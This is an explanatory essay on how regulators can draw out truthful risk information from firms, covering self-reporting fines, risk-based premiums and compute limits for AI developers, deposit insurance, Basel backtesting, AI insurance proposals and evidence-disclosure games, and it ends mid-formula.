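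Even a full waiver needs inspections behind it. Friesen calculates how often a regulator must inspect silent firms to persuade every firm to audit itself, correct any violation and report it. If an audit costs A, correction costs C, a share q of firms are in violation and an inspection detects an existing violation with probability e, the necessary inspection rate is

(C + A/q) / [e(F + C)]

With A = 1, C = 4, F = 46 and e = 0.8, the regulator has to inspect 22.5% of silent firms if one in five firms is in violation, and 60% if one in twenty is. If only one in fifty is, even inspecting every silent firm would not be enough. The required inspection rate rises as violations become rarer because a firm pays for every audit but benefits only when the audit finds a violation.

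Encouraging firms to police themselves is not always worthwhile. If a fifth of firms are in violation and each violation causes harm of 20, self-policing is the cheapest policy when an inspection costs between about 0.4 and 12. The regulator does better to inspect every firm itself if inspections cost less than that, and to inspect none if they cost more. Friesen assumes that the regulator keeps its promise to inspect firms that report nothing, even though all of them are in compliance when the policy works.

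### New products whose harm nobody knows

The choice is harder when looking for harm slows down product development. *Regulation and Responsible Innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2025) models a firm that divides its resources between developing a product and investigating whether it is harmful, which the paper calls "responsible innovation". One of its motivating cases is OpenAI, which disbanded a team working on long-term risks after promising it 20% of the company's computing resources.

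In the model, the regulator represents consumers and can act only once the product is on sale. If someone has established the harm, the regulator can ban the product, or allow it and fine the firm up to the amount of its profit. If no one has, the regulator can investigate, and the law may also let it ban the product without proof of harm. The firm cannot easily modify the product, so the model concerns the search for harm rather than its prevention.

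Suppose the product earns the firm 4 and is worth 6 to consumers before any harm, and the harm is equally likely to be 2 or 22. The average harm of 12 exceeds the total benefit of 10, so the regulator should ban the product if the harm remains unknown. Evidence that the harm is only 2 would keep a product with a net value of 8 on the market. The fine determines who gains from that evidence:

| Fine when the harm is 2 | Consumers' gain from the evidence | Firm's gain from the evidence |
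|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 |

A fine of 4 gives the regulator the right incentive to investigate, because consumers receive the whole gain, but it gives the firm no reason to investigate. Lowering the fine to 1 gives the firm a reason, but the regulator then investigates too little. Figueroa and colleagues prove that, in their model, any set of rules that makes the regulator act efficiently leaves the firm unwilling to investigate.

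If the harm were instead equally likely to be 2 or 6, the regulator would leave the product on sale without further evidence. Evidence could then only lead to a fine for the firm, so no combination of fines, inspection budgets and powers to ban would persuade the firm to look for it. The regulator might investigate too much, because it would count the fines as a gain to consumers and ignore the firm's lost profit.

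For technologies that regulators find hard to assess, Figueroa and colleagues suggest allowing a ban if the harm is still unknown after a limited investigation, and treating a firm leniently if it supplies the evidence of harm. The threat of a ban gives the firm a reason to investigate, and the lower fine lets it keep some of the benefit. However, their model assumes that everything the firm discovers becomes public at once. If the firm could choose what to disclose, they expect that a more cautious regulator would have an ambiguous effect, because investigation would be less attractive to the firm but it would have more reason to find and disclose evidence that could prevent a ban.

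## Premiums and compute limits that depend on reported risk

Regulators can fine a firm after an incident has caused harm. They can also act beforehand on what firms report about their risk, by charging those that report more risk a higher premium or allowing them less compute. This approach is attractive because safe firms avoid limits designed for dangerous ones.

Suppose half of all AI developers are safe and half are dangerous, and each could use up to 10 units of compute a year. A unit is worth $2 million to a safe developer and causes expected harm of $0.5 million to other people. To a dangerous developer, a unit is worth $3 million. Its first five units cause $1 million of expected harm each, and every further unit causes $6 million. The net benefit per developer, in millions of dollars a year, is then:

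| Rule | Safe developer | Dangerous developer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 15 | −5 | 5 |
| Limit of 5 units for everyone | 7.5 | 10 | 8.75 |
| 10 units if safe, 5 if dangerous | 15 | 10 | 12.5 |

The last rule is clearly the best, but the regulator can apply it only if dangerous developers admit what they are.

### Why a menu of limits and premiums can fail

The regulator might try to get this admission by offering a *menu*. A developer that reports low risk gets the larger compute limit, and one that reports high risk gets the smaller limit and pays a lower premium. In the example, a dangerous developer that tells the truth gives up five units of compute worth $15 million to it, so its premium must be at least $15 million lower. But a safe developer values those five units at only $10 million, so it would claim to be dangerous to get the discount.

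No other choice of premiums solves this. Let k be the compute limit, t the premium and v the value of a unit of compute, with the subscript L for low-risk developers and H for high-risk ones. Each type tells the truth only if it does at least as well on its own terms as on the other type's:

v_H k_H − t_H ≥ v_H k_L − t_L

v_L k_L − t_L ≥ v_L k_H − t_H

Adding the two lines removes the premiums and leaves

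(v_H − v_L)(k_H − k_L) ≥ 0

If dangerous developers value compute more, the first bracket is positive, so the second cannot be negative. A menu that both types answer truthfully must therefore give dangerous developers at least as much compute as safe ones. In the example, the best such menu sets a uniform limit of five units. If the limits are equal, the two conditions require equal premiums too, because otherwise every developer would report whichever type had the lower premium.

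Selling compute at a single price would make matters worse. At $2.5 million a unit, the safe developers would buy nothing and the dangerous ones would buy all 10 units, for an average loss of $2.5 million per developer.

The obstacle disappears if more dangerous developers value compute less. If a unit of compute were worth only $1 million to dangerous developers, any discount between $5 million and $10 million would persuade them to accept the tighter limit without attracting safe ones. This might be true of developers that are dangerous because their engineering is poor, but it is less plausible for those that are dangerous because they skip safety tests to release products sooner or because their models are unusually capable.

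### Using later incidents as a check

A menu of terms fails because the regulator's only evidence of a firm's risk is the firm's own report. Incidents provide some further evidence, since dangerous firms have more of them. The regulator can therefore offer better terms to a firm that reports low risk, on condition that the firm pays a charge if it later has an incident.

Suppose the low-risk terms are worth $10 million a year to any firm, and that 10% of dangerous firms and 2% of safe ones have an incident in a given year. If a firm that claimed to be safe must pay a charge of C after an incident, a dangerous firm that makes this claim expects to pay 0.10 × C, so a charge of at least $100 million deters it. A safe firm expects to pay 0.02 × C, so it still prefers the low-risk terms if the charge is at most $500 million. Any charge between these two figures therefore leads only safe firms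 to claim the low-risk terms. Safe firms pay least at the lower end, where the charge averages $2 million a year for terms worth $10 million.

This also works for the compute limits. With equal premiums, five more units of compute are worth $15 million to a dangerous developer and $10 million to a safe one, so the charge must lie between $150 million and $500 million. A workable charge exists because dangerous developers are five times as likely to have an incident but value compute only one and a half times as much. If the chance of an incident were 2.5% for dangerous developers and 2% for safe ones, the charge would have to be at least $600 million and at most $500 million, so no charge would work by itself.

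Adjusting the premium can reduce the charge needed. If the larger limit costs an extra $8.75 million, a charge of $62.5 million is just enough. A dangerous developer that lies then gains $15 million of compute and expects to pay $15 million for it, while a safe developer breaks even. Safe developers therefore pay the higher premium, the reverse of what people usually mean by risk-based pricing.

These schemes assume that each firm knows how risky it is, which may not be true of AI developers, and that it can pay. If a danger produces an incident in one year out of a thousand, deterring a lie worth $10 million takes a charge of $10 billion after an incident. The regulator must also commit to collecting the charge, which it will find unpleasant. When the scheme works, only safe firms report low risk, so every firm that pays the charge is a safe firm that was unlucky. A sympathetic official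 would waive the charge, but dangerous firms that expected a waiver would claim to be safe.

### The temptation to hide the incident

The example so far assumes that the regulator learns of every incident. If the regulator instead relies on firms to report incidents, a firm that reported low risk loses $100 million by reporting one. Suppose the regulator would discover a hidden incident with a probability of 0.3. Under Kaplow and Shavell's condition for self-reporting, the fine for hiding the incident must then be at least $100 million ÷ 0.3, or about $333 million. If publicity would cost the firm another $50 million whether the firm reported the incident or the regulator discovered it, the minimum fine rises to $450 million.

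If the fine for hiding incidents were smaller, firms could lie about their risk as well as hide incidents. Suppose the law caps the fine at $200 million. A firm that has an incident then hides it and expects to pay $60 million. A dangerous firm that claims to be safe therefore expects to pay only 0.10 × $60 million, or $6 million, for terms worth $10 million, so it lies. Raising the charge on reported incidents to $500 million would not stop this, because no firm would report one.

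The minimum fine for hiding is the value of the low-risk terms divided by both the chance of an incident and the chance of detection. For terms worth $10 million, it is:

| Chance of detection | Incidents strike 10% of dangerous firms a year | Incidents strike 1% of dangerous firms a year |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $111 million | $1.1 billion |
| 50% | $200 million | $2 billion |
| 30% | $333 million | $3.3 billion |
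| 10% | $1 billion | $10 billion |

The rules that encourage firms to report risk honestly beforehand thus also create a temptation to hide incidents afterwards. Only firms that reported low risk face this temptation, because those that reported high risk pay no charge when an incident occurs. There is disagreement about how often real firms hide incidents, but a regulator can limit the problem by attaching the charge to events that outsiders would notice anyway.

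### Deposit insurance

Banking regulators have the longest experience with setting terms that depend on risks only the firm knows. A deposit insurer charges each bank a premium and repays depositors if the bank fails. A flat premium makes safe banks subsidise risky ones, so economists have asked whether the insurer could charge each bank a fair premium, equal to the insurer's expected payout for that bank.

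Chan, Greenbaum and Thakor (1992) proved in *Is Fairly Priced Deposit Insurance Possible?* that, in a competitive, deregulated market, no scheme can both charge banks for risk and get them to report it truthfully unless the insurer subsidises deposits. The one exception is when the insurer is less averse to risk than anyone else in the economy. In their model, banks choose among premiums that depend on how much capital they report, but they extend the result to other ways of sorting banks.

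Suppose the insurer expects to pay out 0.2 on a safe bank and 1.0 on a risky one, and charges exactly those amounts. A risky bank that tells the truth pays 1.0 for cover worth 1.0, so it gains nothing from the insurance and has nothing to lose by lying. If it claims to be safe, it gets the same cover for 0.2.

The insurer could demand more capital from any bank that claims to be safe. Suppose this halves the expected payouts, to 0.1 for a safe bank and 0.5 for a risky one. The fair premium for a safe bank falls to 0.1, and a risky bank that claims to be safe still gains 0.4 by paying it. More capital shrinks this gain but does not remove it as long as the risky bank remains more likely than the safe one to need a payout. The example assumes that banks can raise capital at a fair price, so holding more does not itself make them worse off. To get risky banks to report truthfully, the insurer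 would have to charge them at most 0.6 for cover worth 1.0, which is a subsidy of 0.4.

The result assumes that competition has removed every other source of profit. A bank with a valuable licence would have something to lose if the insurer caught it lying. Kupiec and O'Brien (1998), in *Deposit Insurance, Bank Incentives, and the Design of Regulatory Policy*, point out that all the formal analyses use highly simplified models of banks. The theorem is therefore better evidence that fair pricing is difficult than that real insurers cannot improve on a flat premium.

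### When the insurer does not promise to audit

Audits could catch banks that lie, but only if banks expect the regulator to carry them out. In *Regulatory Practices and the Impossibility to Extract Truthful Risk Information*, a regulator ties a bank's premium and its limits on deposits and loans to the risk it reports. The regulator commits to these terms but decides whether to audit only after reading the report. The paper argues that bank supervisors behave this way, partly because audits are expensive and partly because a public intervention can frighten investors.

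If audits cost too much, the regulator never uses them and relies on the menu alone. It can still get truthful reports, but it has to leave the high-risk bank with extra profit and hold the low-risk bank below its efficient level of business. The menu inequality also suggests that the restriction would fall on the low-risk bank.

If audits are cheap enough to use, some high-risk banks lie about their risk, just as some firms hide incidents when the regulator has not committed to inspections. The share of high-risk banks that lie follows the same formula as the share of incidents that firms hide. The cost of an audit replaces the cost of an inspection, and the profit the regulator seizes from a liar replaces its gain from catching a hidden incident. (The paper's formula has a plus sign where its own condition for auditing implies a minus.) If a quarter of banks are high-risk, an audit costs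 1, and a lying bank's profit is 20, then about 16% of high-risk banks lie and 5% of low-risk reports are false. If an audit costs 4, 75% of high-risk banks lie.

In this equilibrium, the regulator audits half of all low-risk reports. Honest high-risk banks make no profit under the best contract. A high-risk bank that reports low risk gains 20 if it is not audited and loses 20 if it is, so a 50% chance of an audit makes it indifferent between lying and telling the truth. Even this much auditing does not make every report honest. The paper also acknowledges that seizing all of a bank's profits is harsher than what regulators usually do. It proposes a political commitment to detect and punish false reports, with clear sanctions and enough money for large audit campaigns.

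### The Basel multiplier

Rules on trading losses come closer to charging firms for incidents that contradict their reports. Each day, a bank that uses its own model estimates its *value at risk*, the loss it expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. Its required capital is normally a multiple of this estimate, so a low estimate saves it money. Supervisors check the model by *backtesting*. They count the *exceptions*, which are the days in the past 250 trading days when the bank's loss exceeded the estimate. Too many exceptions raise the multiplier.

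As of December 2026, the US rules for national banks, published in eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), still contain the older of two schedules. The newer one is in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, an international standard that nominally took effect in January 2023 but that each country has to adopt for itself.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier in US rules | Multiplier in the newer Basel standard |
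|---|---|---|
| 4 or fewer | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 3.40 | 1.70 |
| 6 | 3.50 | 1.76 |
| 7 | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| 8 | 3.75 | 1.88 |
| 9 | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | 4.00 | 2.00 |

The newer multiplier is half the size of the older one, but it is not half as strict, because the two apply to different measures of loss. Each multiplier's highest value is a third larger than its lowest.

The Federal Reserve is still preparing to finalise its version of the new rules, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (December 2026). The EU was due to apply the rules in full from January 2027, but in June the European Commission decided to delay them by three years to see what the United States and Britain would do, according to Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards*. When the delay was announced, EU governments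 or the European Parliament could still veto it.

Whether the multiplier makes honesty pay is easy to calculate. Suppose a bank's daily results follow a normal distribution and its true value at risk is 100. If it reports the same fraction of this every day, the US schedule gives the following averages:

| Reported value at risk | Expected exceptions | Average multiplier | Average capital required |
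|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.05 | 305 |
| 90 | 4.5 | 3.26 | 294 |
| 80 | 7.8 | 3.67 | 293 |
| 70 | 12.9 | 3.95 | 277 |
| 50 | 30.6 | 4.00 | 200 |

The schedule takes away most, but not all, of what a bank gains by understating its risk by up to a fifth. It does little against a bank that understates its risk by half, because the multiplier stops rising at ten exceptions. Supervisors therefore need a heavier sanction, and under the newer standard they may forbid a bank with ten or more exceptions from using its model at all. An individual trading desk loses the right to use its model after more than 12 exceptions in a year, and must then calculate capital by the *standardised approach*, a formula that is the same for every bank.

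Banks that report their risk honestly can still face higher capital requirements by chance. The Basel Committee calculates that an accurate model produces exactly five exceptions in 6.7% of samples and five or more in about 11%. The standard therefore starts with moderate increases and reserves the severe response for results that an accurate model would almost never produce.

Banks count their own exceptions and have a reason to hide them. *Regulatory back testing and multiplication factors*, the UK version of the older European rule, requires a bank to notify its supervisor of an exception within five working days. Under the newer standard, a bank must explain every exception in writing, and a day with missing data counts as an exception, so a bank can't lower its count by losing records. A trading loss also appears in the bank's accounts, which makes it harder to hide than a near miss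 in a laboratory.

Backtesting works because a loss expected on one trading day in a hundred happens two or three times a year. Nobody could use it to check a firm's estimate of a catastrophe expected once in a thousand years. Requirements that don't depend on reported risk, such as the leverage ratio, give regulators some protection against errors in such estimates.

Banks can also avoid this checking by giving up their models. *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026) reports that Bank of Montreal and UBS, which already operate under the new rules, both chose the standardised approach. *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that a softer, US-inspired version of the rules is likely to bring only a small increase in the use of models. If checks make risk-based terms too burdensome, firms may prefer a uniform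 formula, and the regulator then loses the information the terms were meant to draw out.

### A fee for each training run

A large enough AI disaster could bankrupt the developer responsible, so the threat of damages afterwards does little to deter developers. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes collecting the money beforehand. Any developer training a model above a certain size would have to join a government insurance scheme and pay a fee for each training run. The fee would depend on *effective compute*, the number of operations multiplied by an estimate of how efficient the developer's algorithms are.

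Trout contrasts this with the fees that the US government once charged nuclear plants for similar cover. The government multiplied a plant's maximum power output by a fixed number, so an operator could reduce its fee only by designing a smaller plant. To price risk more accurately under the proposal, the government would regularly survey experts, including developers, about how likely a model of a given size is to cause a particular disaster.

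The survey would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert answers the question and predicts how the others will answer. Experts earn a reward if their answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. For example, if 30% of experts say that the chance of disaster is above 1%, but on average the experts predicted that only 20% would say so, those who gave that answer earn a reward. The method assumes that people tend to think their own opinion is more common than others think it is. Each expert therefore expects the others to underestimate how common their opinion is, and does best by stating it, provided that most other experts are honest too.

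Developers have a competing reason to understate the risk, because a lower estimate reduces their fees. Trout suggests making the survey payments much larger, surveying mostly independent experts, or ignoring a developer's own answers when calculating its fee. Trout notes that under the last option, developers could all gain by agreeing to give low estimates, but each could raise its competitors' fees by breaking the agreement. That may prevent collusion, but it also gives a developer a reason to exaggerate the danger of its competitors' models. Trout would fine collusion heavily and reward whistleblowers.

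The menu inequality suggests that a fee based mainly on compute has another weakness. The fee is a price per unit of compute, so the developers who value compute most will pay it. If they are also the most dangerous, the fee will discourage safer developers first. The fee avoids this only if the survey can distinguish developers by how careful they are, but Trout's sample question is about a model's size.

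In a later article, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) defends cruder pricing, arguing that premiums based on company size or scale of deployment still rise with activity and so slow the whole industry down, even if they do not reward individual care. (Trout works for a company that promotes AI insurance, but completed the research before joining it.) Cyber insurers used to rely on long annual questionnaires, but now have less need to ask customers about risk because they continuously scan customers' systems for weaknesses.

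The same article describes how insurance can encourage concealment. After some cyberattacks, insurers supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This reduced the insurer's exposure to lawsuits, but the company learned less about how to prevent the next attack. Trout thinks only policy can fix this, through disclosure requirements and clearer rules on who is liable.

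Trout also discusses a proposal by Weil that comes closer to charging for incidents. Under it, courts would award punitive damages for smaller harms that are correlated with catastrophic risk. These harms happen more often than catastrophes, and a developer would still be solvent when it had to pay. Trout objects that useful warning signs may be hard to find, that courts would estimate the correlation inconsistently, and that developers might respond by hiring better lawyers.

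### Penalties for declaring the wrong model

*Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) works out penalties for a narrower kind of false report. The contracts insure companies that use *AI agents*, programs that can take actions such as issuing refunds. The company declares which AI model runs its agent and pays a toll on each risky action, with lower tolls for more reliable models. It could save money by declaring a reliable model and using a less reliable one. The insurer compares the agent's record of failures and destructive actions with the record it would expect from the declared model, and charges a penalty if they do not match.

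Chen proves that companies will tell the truth if and only if the penalty is at least the gain from a false declaration divided by the chance of detecting it. The $333 million fine for hiding an incident was calculated the same way. If several kinds of company might make the same false declaration, the penalty must be large enough to deter the one with the highest ratio of gain to chance of detection, which may not be the one that gains most. For example, deterring a company that gains $10,000 and has a 50% chance of detection requires a penalty of $20,000, but deterring one that gains $5,000 and has a 10% chance requires $50,000. If the insurer has no chance of detecting a profitable lie, no finite penalty can deter it.

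The contract must also cover actions that the insurer cannot evaluate. Some models produce garbled instructions that fail before the system can price them. If the insurer treats these failures as harmless, it rewards companies for using models that don't work. In an example based on test data, an average action carries a toll of about $7,131, a successful one is worth $1,350 to the company, and a failed one costs it $500. The company therefore loses about $5,781 on each action with a reliable model but only $500 with a model that always fails. A fee of more than about $5,280 for each failure would make the reliable model the better choice. The tolls in this example are about five times the actual average loss, so the problem would be smaller under accurate pricing. Still, like the Basel rule on missing data, the fee is meant to stop firms from profiting when nobody can measure their risk.

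Companies could also divide their activity to stay below a threshold. In Chen's example, an agent can issue $100 of refunds through each account before paying any toll, so a company could issue $1,000 through ten accounts and pay nothing. Chen proposes adding up the refunds from all accounts under common control and charging a toll of $500 on the total. A compute limit would need a similar rule to stop developers from spreading their training across subsidiaries.

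### Taking away compute after an incident

Trout's fee rises with compute but does not depend on incidents. Chen's penalties depend on an agent's record, but they are monetary. Neither scheme sets how much compute a developer may use based on its incidents.

If compute limits depended directly on reported risk, the regulator would not need to know what compute is worth to each type of developer, as it would when setting a fine. Suppose a developer that reports low risk gets 10 units of compute a year instead of 5, but loses K units if it has an incident. A dangerous developer with a 10% chance of an incident gains 5 units by lying and expects to lose 0.10 × K, so K must be at least 50 to deter it. A safe developer with a 2% chance gains 5 units by reporting truthfully and expects to lose 0.02 × K, so K can be at most 250 if it is still to report low risk. Dangerous developers may value compute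 more, but the gain and the loss are both in compute, so the value of a unit cancels out.

The fifty-unit penalty would take away a developer's entire allowance for five years, and it would fall on safe developers that were unlucky. Unlike a fine, which transfers money to another party, unused compute benefits nobody. In the example, these shutdowns would cost about $1.5 million a year per safe developer, compared with the $7.5 million a year that each gains from the larger limit. The arrangement would still be better than a uniform limit of five units, if the regulator were willing to close a safe company for five years.

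Developers would be even more tempted to hide an incident. If the regulator had a 0.3 probability of detecting a hidden incident, it would have to take about 167 units, or nearly 17 years of compute, from a developer it caught to deter concealment. Few companies would survive that long without training a model, so the regulator would have to use fines instead. In the example, the fine would have to be at least $500 million, and to calculate it the regulator would again need to know how much a dangerous developer values compute.

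## Checking evidence instead of taking the firm's word

Fines and compute penalties have to be large when the regulator starts with only a firm's word about its own risk. If every firm can instead prove its risk with verifiable evidence, such as a laboratory report, the regulator may not need to promise anything in advance.

### Why silence gives a firm away

Suppose a third of firms have a risk of 0.1, a third 0.6 and a third 0.8. Each firm knows its own risk, can prove it at no cost and wants the laxest rule it can get. When the regulator cannot tell firms apart, it sets the same stringency for all of them, equal to their average risk.

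If no firm proved its risk, every firm would be treated as having the average risk, 0.5. A firm with a risk of 0.1 does better by proving it. The average risk of the firms that stay silent is then 0.7, so a firm with a risk of 0.6 also gains by proving its risk. That leaves only the riskiest firms, which are treated as having a risk of 0.8 whether or not they prove it. Economists call this *unravelling*.

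Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a general version for a salesman who may conceal facts about a product but cannot misreport them. The buyer assumes that the salesman withholds only bad news, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman does best by disclosing everything. The babbling equilibrium of cheap talk disappears, because a buyer acting in their own interest would not ignore proof. Milgrom notes that Grossman had made essentially the same argument, and suggests that such models also fit a regulated firm and its regulator.

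The same reasoning applies to the common model. If the regulator assumes that a silent firm has a risk of 1, a firm that proves its risk gets a rule that is stricter than it wants by b, and a firm that stays silent gets one that is stricter still. Every firm therefore proves its risk, however large b is, and the regulator's loss is zero. The best binding minimum leaves the regulator with a loss of 0.0023 at b = 0.05. Firms would still prefer the binding minimum, because their expected loss is 0.0003 under it and 0.0025 when they prove their risk.

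### When silence has an innocent explanation

Milgrom assumed that the buyer can detect when the salesman is withholding something. A regulator often cannot, because a silent firm may never have run the test. Dye analysed this possibility in 1985, in work on company accounts. In the example with three risk levels, suppose that some firms have no evidence and that their average risk is 0.5:

| Firms with no evidence | Firms that hide their evidence | Stringency for silent firms |
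|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 0.80 |
| 10% | Those with a risk of 0.8 | 0.73 |
| 25% | Those with a risk of 0.8 | 0.65 |
| 50% | Those with a risk of 0.6 or 0.8 | 0.58 |
| 90% | Those with a risk of 0.6 or 0.8 | 0.51 |

The safest firms always disclose their evidence. The riskiest stay silent, so the regulator can't distinguish them from firms that have no evidence, and those firms get a stricter rule as a result. Silence protects the riskiest firms more when more firms lack evidence, so infrequent product testing in an industry helps companies that have tested and found something bad.

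Unravelling also stops early if proof is burdensome. Suppose again that every firm has evidence of its risk, but proving that risk burdens a firm as much as 0.3 of extra stringency would. A firm with a risk of 0.1 still proves it, because its total burden is then 0.4, compared with at least 0.5 if it stays silent. A firm with a risk of 0.6 stays silent, because it would bear 0.9 by proving its risk and at most 0.8 by staying silent. It gets the same stringency of 0.7 as a firm with a risk of 0.8.

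For AI developers, one drawback of providing proof is that it exposes trade secrets. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists as a priority hardware that would let companies prove they are keeping their commitments without revealing proprietary information.

A regulator may also have too little time to read everything. Milgrom considers a buyer who can absorb only a few of the salesman's facts, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable ones. Similarly, if a firm has run ten safety tests and the regulator can study only three, the firm will show it the best three. If the regulator knows that there were ten, it can still infer that the other seven were no better than the worst of the three it saw.

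When firms disclose too little on their own, the regulator can threaten to make disclosure compulsory. *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat* (Suijs and Wielhouwer, 2019) models two firms that compete for an investor's money and choose how precise their reports will be before they know what the reports will contain. Without a threat, the firms may prefer vague reports, because a precise report of bad news would drive the investor away. With a threat, they usually disclose just enough to make regulation not worth its cost. Sometimes one firm has to disclose more than the other, and the threat can then fail because each waits for the other to do so. The paper mentions that American companies disclosed more about their environmental liabilities in the early 1990s, when the Securities and Exchange Commission threatened to act. The disclosures were still insufficient, and further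 rules followed in 1996.

### When a promise adds nothing

If a quarter of firms have no evidence and the rest divide equally among the three risk levels, silent firms get a stringency of 0.65. This is 0.15 too strict for the firms with no evidence and 0.15 too lax for the riskiest. The regulator might hope to do better by promising in advance to reward firms that reveal bad evidence.

A firm that can prove its risk is 0.8 can choose to stay silent, so it comes forward only if the rule for proven high risk is no stricter than the rule for silence. The regulator would prefer a stricter rule for proven high risk, because firms with no evidence are safer on average. It could separate the two groups by promising a strictness of 0.6 for proof of high risk and 0.7 for silence, but each rule would then be 0.2 away from the right level for its group. The best it can do is set both at 0.65, as it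 would have done without a promise.

Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017), in *Evidence Games*, proved that this holds for a whole class of games, in which the regulator gets the same outcome whether it commits to a policy beforehand or decides after seeing the evidence. The conditions are as follows:

- All firms want the laxest possible rule, whatever their risk.
- Whatever the regulator believes about a firm, one stringency is best, and its payoff falls steadily as it moves away from that point in either direction. Squared losses meet this condition. (The payoffs must also be smooth.)
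- A firm can always reveal everything it has. If it can pass for a second firm by withholding evidence, it can also pass for any firm that the second could pass for.
- Firms lean slightly towards the truth. They reveal everything when they would gain nothing by withholding it, and there is a tiny chance that they reveal everything anyway.

Hart and colleagues show that the result can fail if any one of these conditions is dropped. Without the last condition, the regulator could suspect any firm that shows a good test result of hiding a bad one. Firms would then gain nothing by showing good results and might show none. The regulator would then benefit from publishing in advance how it will treat good results.

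Hart and colleagues apply their theorem to the right to remain silent and conclude that courts should be free to draw adverse inferences from a defendant's silence. This means a regulator should not promise to give silent firms the benefit of the doubt. If the regulator in the example promised silent firms 0.5, the right level for those with no evidence, firms with a risk of 0.6 would hide as well, and the regulator's avoidable loss would rise from 0.011 to 0.025.

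The theorem does not carry over to cheap talk in the common model, because riskier firms there want stricter rules. A regulator can use this difference in what firms want only if it can commit. Hart and colleagues illustrate the point with a dean who sets professors' salaries. When their figures are converted into stringencies, half of all firms have a risk of 0.4, no evidence and a preference for the laxest rule. The other half can prove a risk of 0.7 and want a stringency of 0.5.

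Without a commitment from the regulator, the riskier firms stay silent. If they revealed themselves, the regulator would set 0.7 for them and 0.4 for silent firms, and they would rather have 0.4. All firms therefore get 0.55, which is wrong by 0.15 for each of them. If the regulator instead promises silent firms 0.3, a riskier firm is 0.2 away from its preferred rule whether or not it stays silent, so it is willing to show its evidence and accept 0.7. The regulator is then wrong by 0.1, and only for the safer half of firms. But it has to keep giving those firms 0.3 when it would rather give them 0.4.

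Hart and colleagues also leave out inspections. A regulator that can inspect silent firms still gains by committing to do so.

### When the firm decides what evidence exists

Hart and colleagues take a firm's evidence as given. The main objection to relying on evidence is that a firm often has to produce it first, and may choose not to if the regulator will see it. Leitner and Yilmaz (2019), in *Regulating a model*, show that monitoring a bank's risk models more closely can cause the bank to produce less information, even if monitoring is free.

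In Leitner and Yilmaz's example, a bank owes 1 and wants to invest 1 in a risky project. There are four equally likely states of the world. If the project fails, the bank's creditors bear part of the loss, so shareholders sometimes want a project that is bad for society:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project's value to society | −0.80 | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
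| Project's value to shareholders | −0.17 | 0.22 | −0.08 | 0.60 |

The bank can build a detailed model that identifies the state, a rough model that shows only whether it is state 1, or both. The regulator cannot tell the bank which to build. The regulator allows the investment if, given what the regulator knows, the project's average value to society is positive.

If the regulator sees everything, a bank with a detailed model can invest only in state 4, and its shareholders gain 0.15 on average. With the rough model alone, it can invest in states 2, 3 and 4, because the average value to society across these is slightly positive. Shareholders then gain 0.185, so the bank builds only the rough model. If the regulator instead agrees to look only at the rough model, the bank builds both. It uses the detailed one to avoid investing in state 3, where its shareholders would lose, and this benefits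 society too.

The result reverses if the bank owes only 0.8. Shareholders then bear more of the losses themselves, and the detailed model is worth building even under full monitoring:

| Bank's debt | What the regulator sees | What the bank builds | When it invests | Average value to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Everything | Rough model | States 2, 3 and 4 | 0.05 |
| 1.0 | Rough model only | Both | States 2 and 4 | 0.10 |
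| 0.8 | Everything | Detailed model | State 4 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | Rough model only | Both | States 2 and 4 | 0.10 |

Commitment therefore matters again, but now the regulator has to promise not to demand the more indebted bank's detailed model. Once the bank has built the model, the regulator could raise the value to society from 0.10 to 0.15 by demanding to see it, but a bank that expected this demand would never build the model.

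In their general model, Leitner and Yilmaz find that full monitoring is best when a bank gains either a great deal or very little from better information, and that partial monitoring is best in between. A bank that gains a great deal will produce the information even if it is fully monitored. One that gains very little would produce it only if the regulator hardly ever looked, and the regulator would then learn almost nothing. To choose between full and partial monitoring, the regulator would have to know how much the bank gains, which is hard when the bank understands its own business better.

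Leitner and Yilmaz cite evidence that banks keep some of what they know from regulators. It comes from a study by Behn, Haselmann and Vig of German banks that were moving to capital rules based on their own models. The banks reported lower probabilities of default for loans already under the new rules than for loans still under the old ones. But they charged higher interest on the loans under the new rules, and more of those borrowers defaulted. This shows that the banks' reports understated the risk, but it does not show that closer monitoring would have led them to produce worse models.

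### Testing the product instead of asking the firm

A regulator can avoid some of these problems by having the product tested before its full release, as in the two-stage policy that Guerreiro and colleagues propose for AI. The regulator decides whether to require a trial and how many users to include, and it doesn't need to know what the developer believes about the risk.

A tax does depend on those beliefs. Suppose an algorithm is worth 10 per user. The regulator thinks it is equally likely to cause harm of 4 or 20, an average of 12, while the developer is more optimistic and expects harm of 6. If the developer must pay for whatever harm occurs, it expects to make 4 per user and releases the algorithm, although the regulator expects a net loss of 2. Doubling the charge would stop the release, but a developer with different beliefs would need a different charge. Under the two-stage policy,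 the regulator orders a trial. It approves the algorithm if the harm turns out to be 4, for a net gain of 6, and withdraws it if the harm is 20. The average gain is 3 per user, before the cost of the trial.

The policy also requires little commitment, since the regulator does what looks best at each stage. But the regulator acts on its own estimate of the harm, so an overly pessimistic one will order unnecessary trials. Guerreiro and colleagues cite pilot schemes for self-driving cars and the sandboxes that more than 50 financial regulators have adopted since Britain's did so in 2015. Many of the faults that such trials are meant to find, such as a confusing product or a car that brakes too late, are likely to show up quickly.

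### Harms that a trial would miss

In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the chance that a trial with n users reveals anything about the risk is

(n/κ)^α

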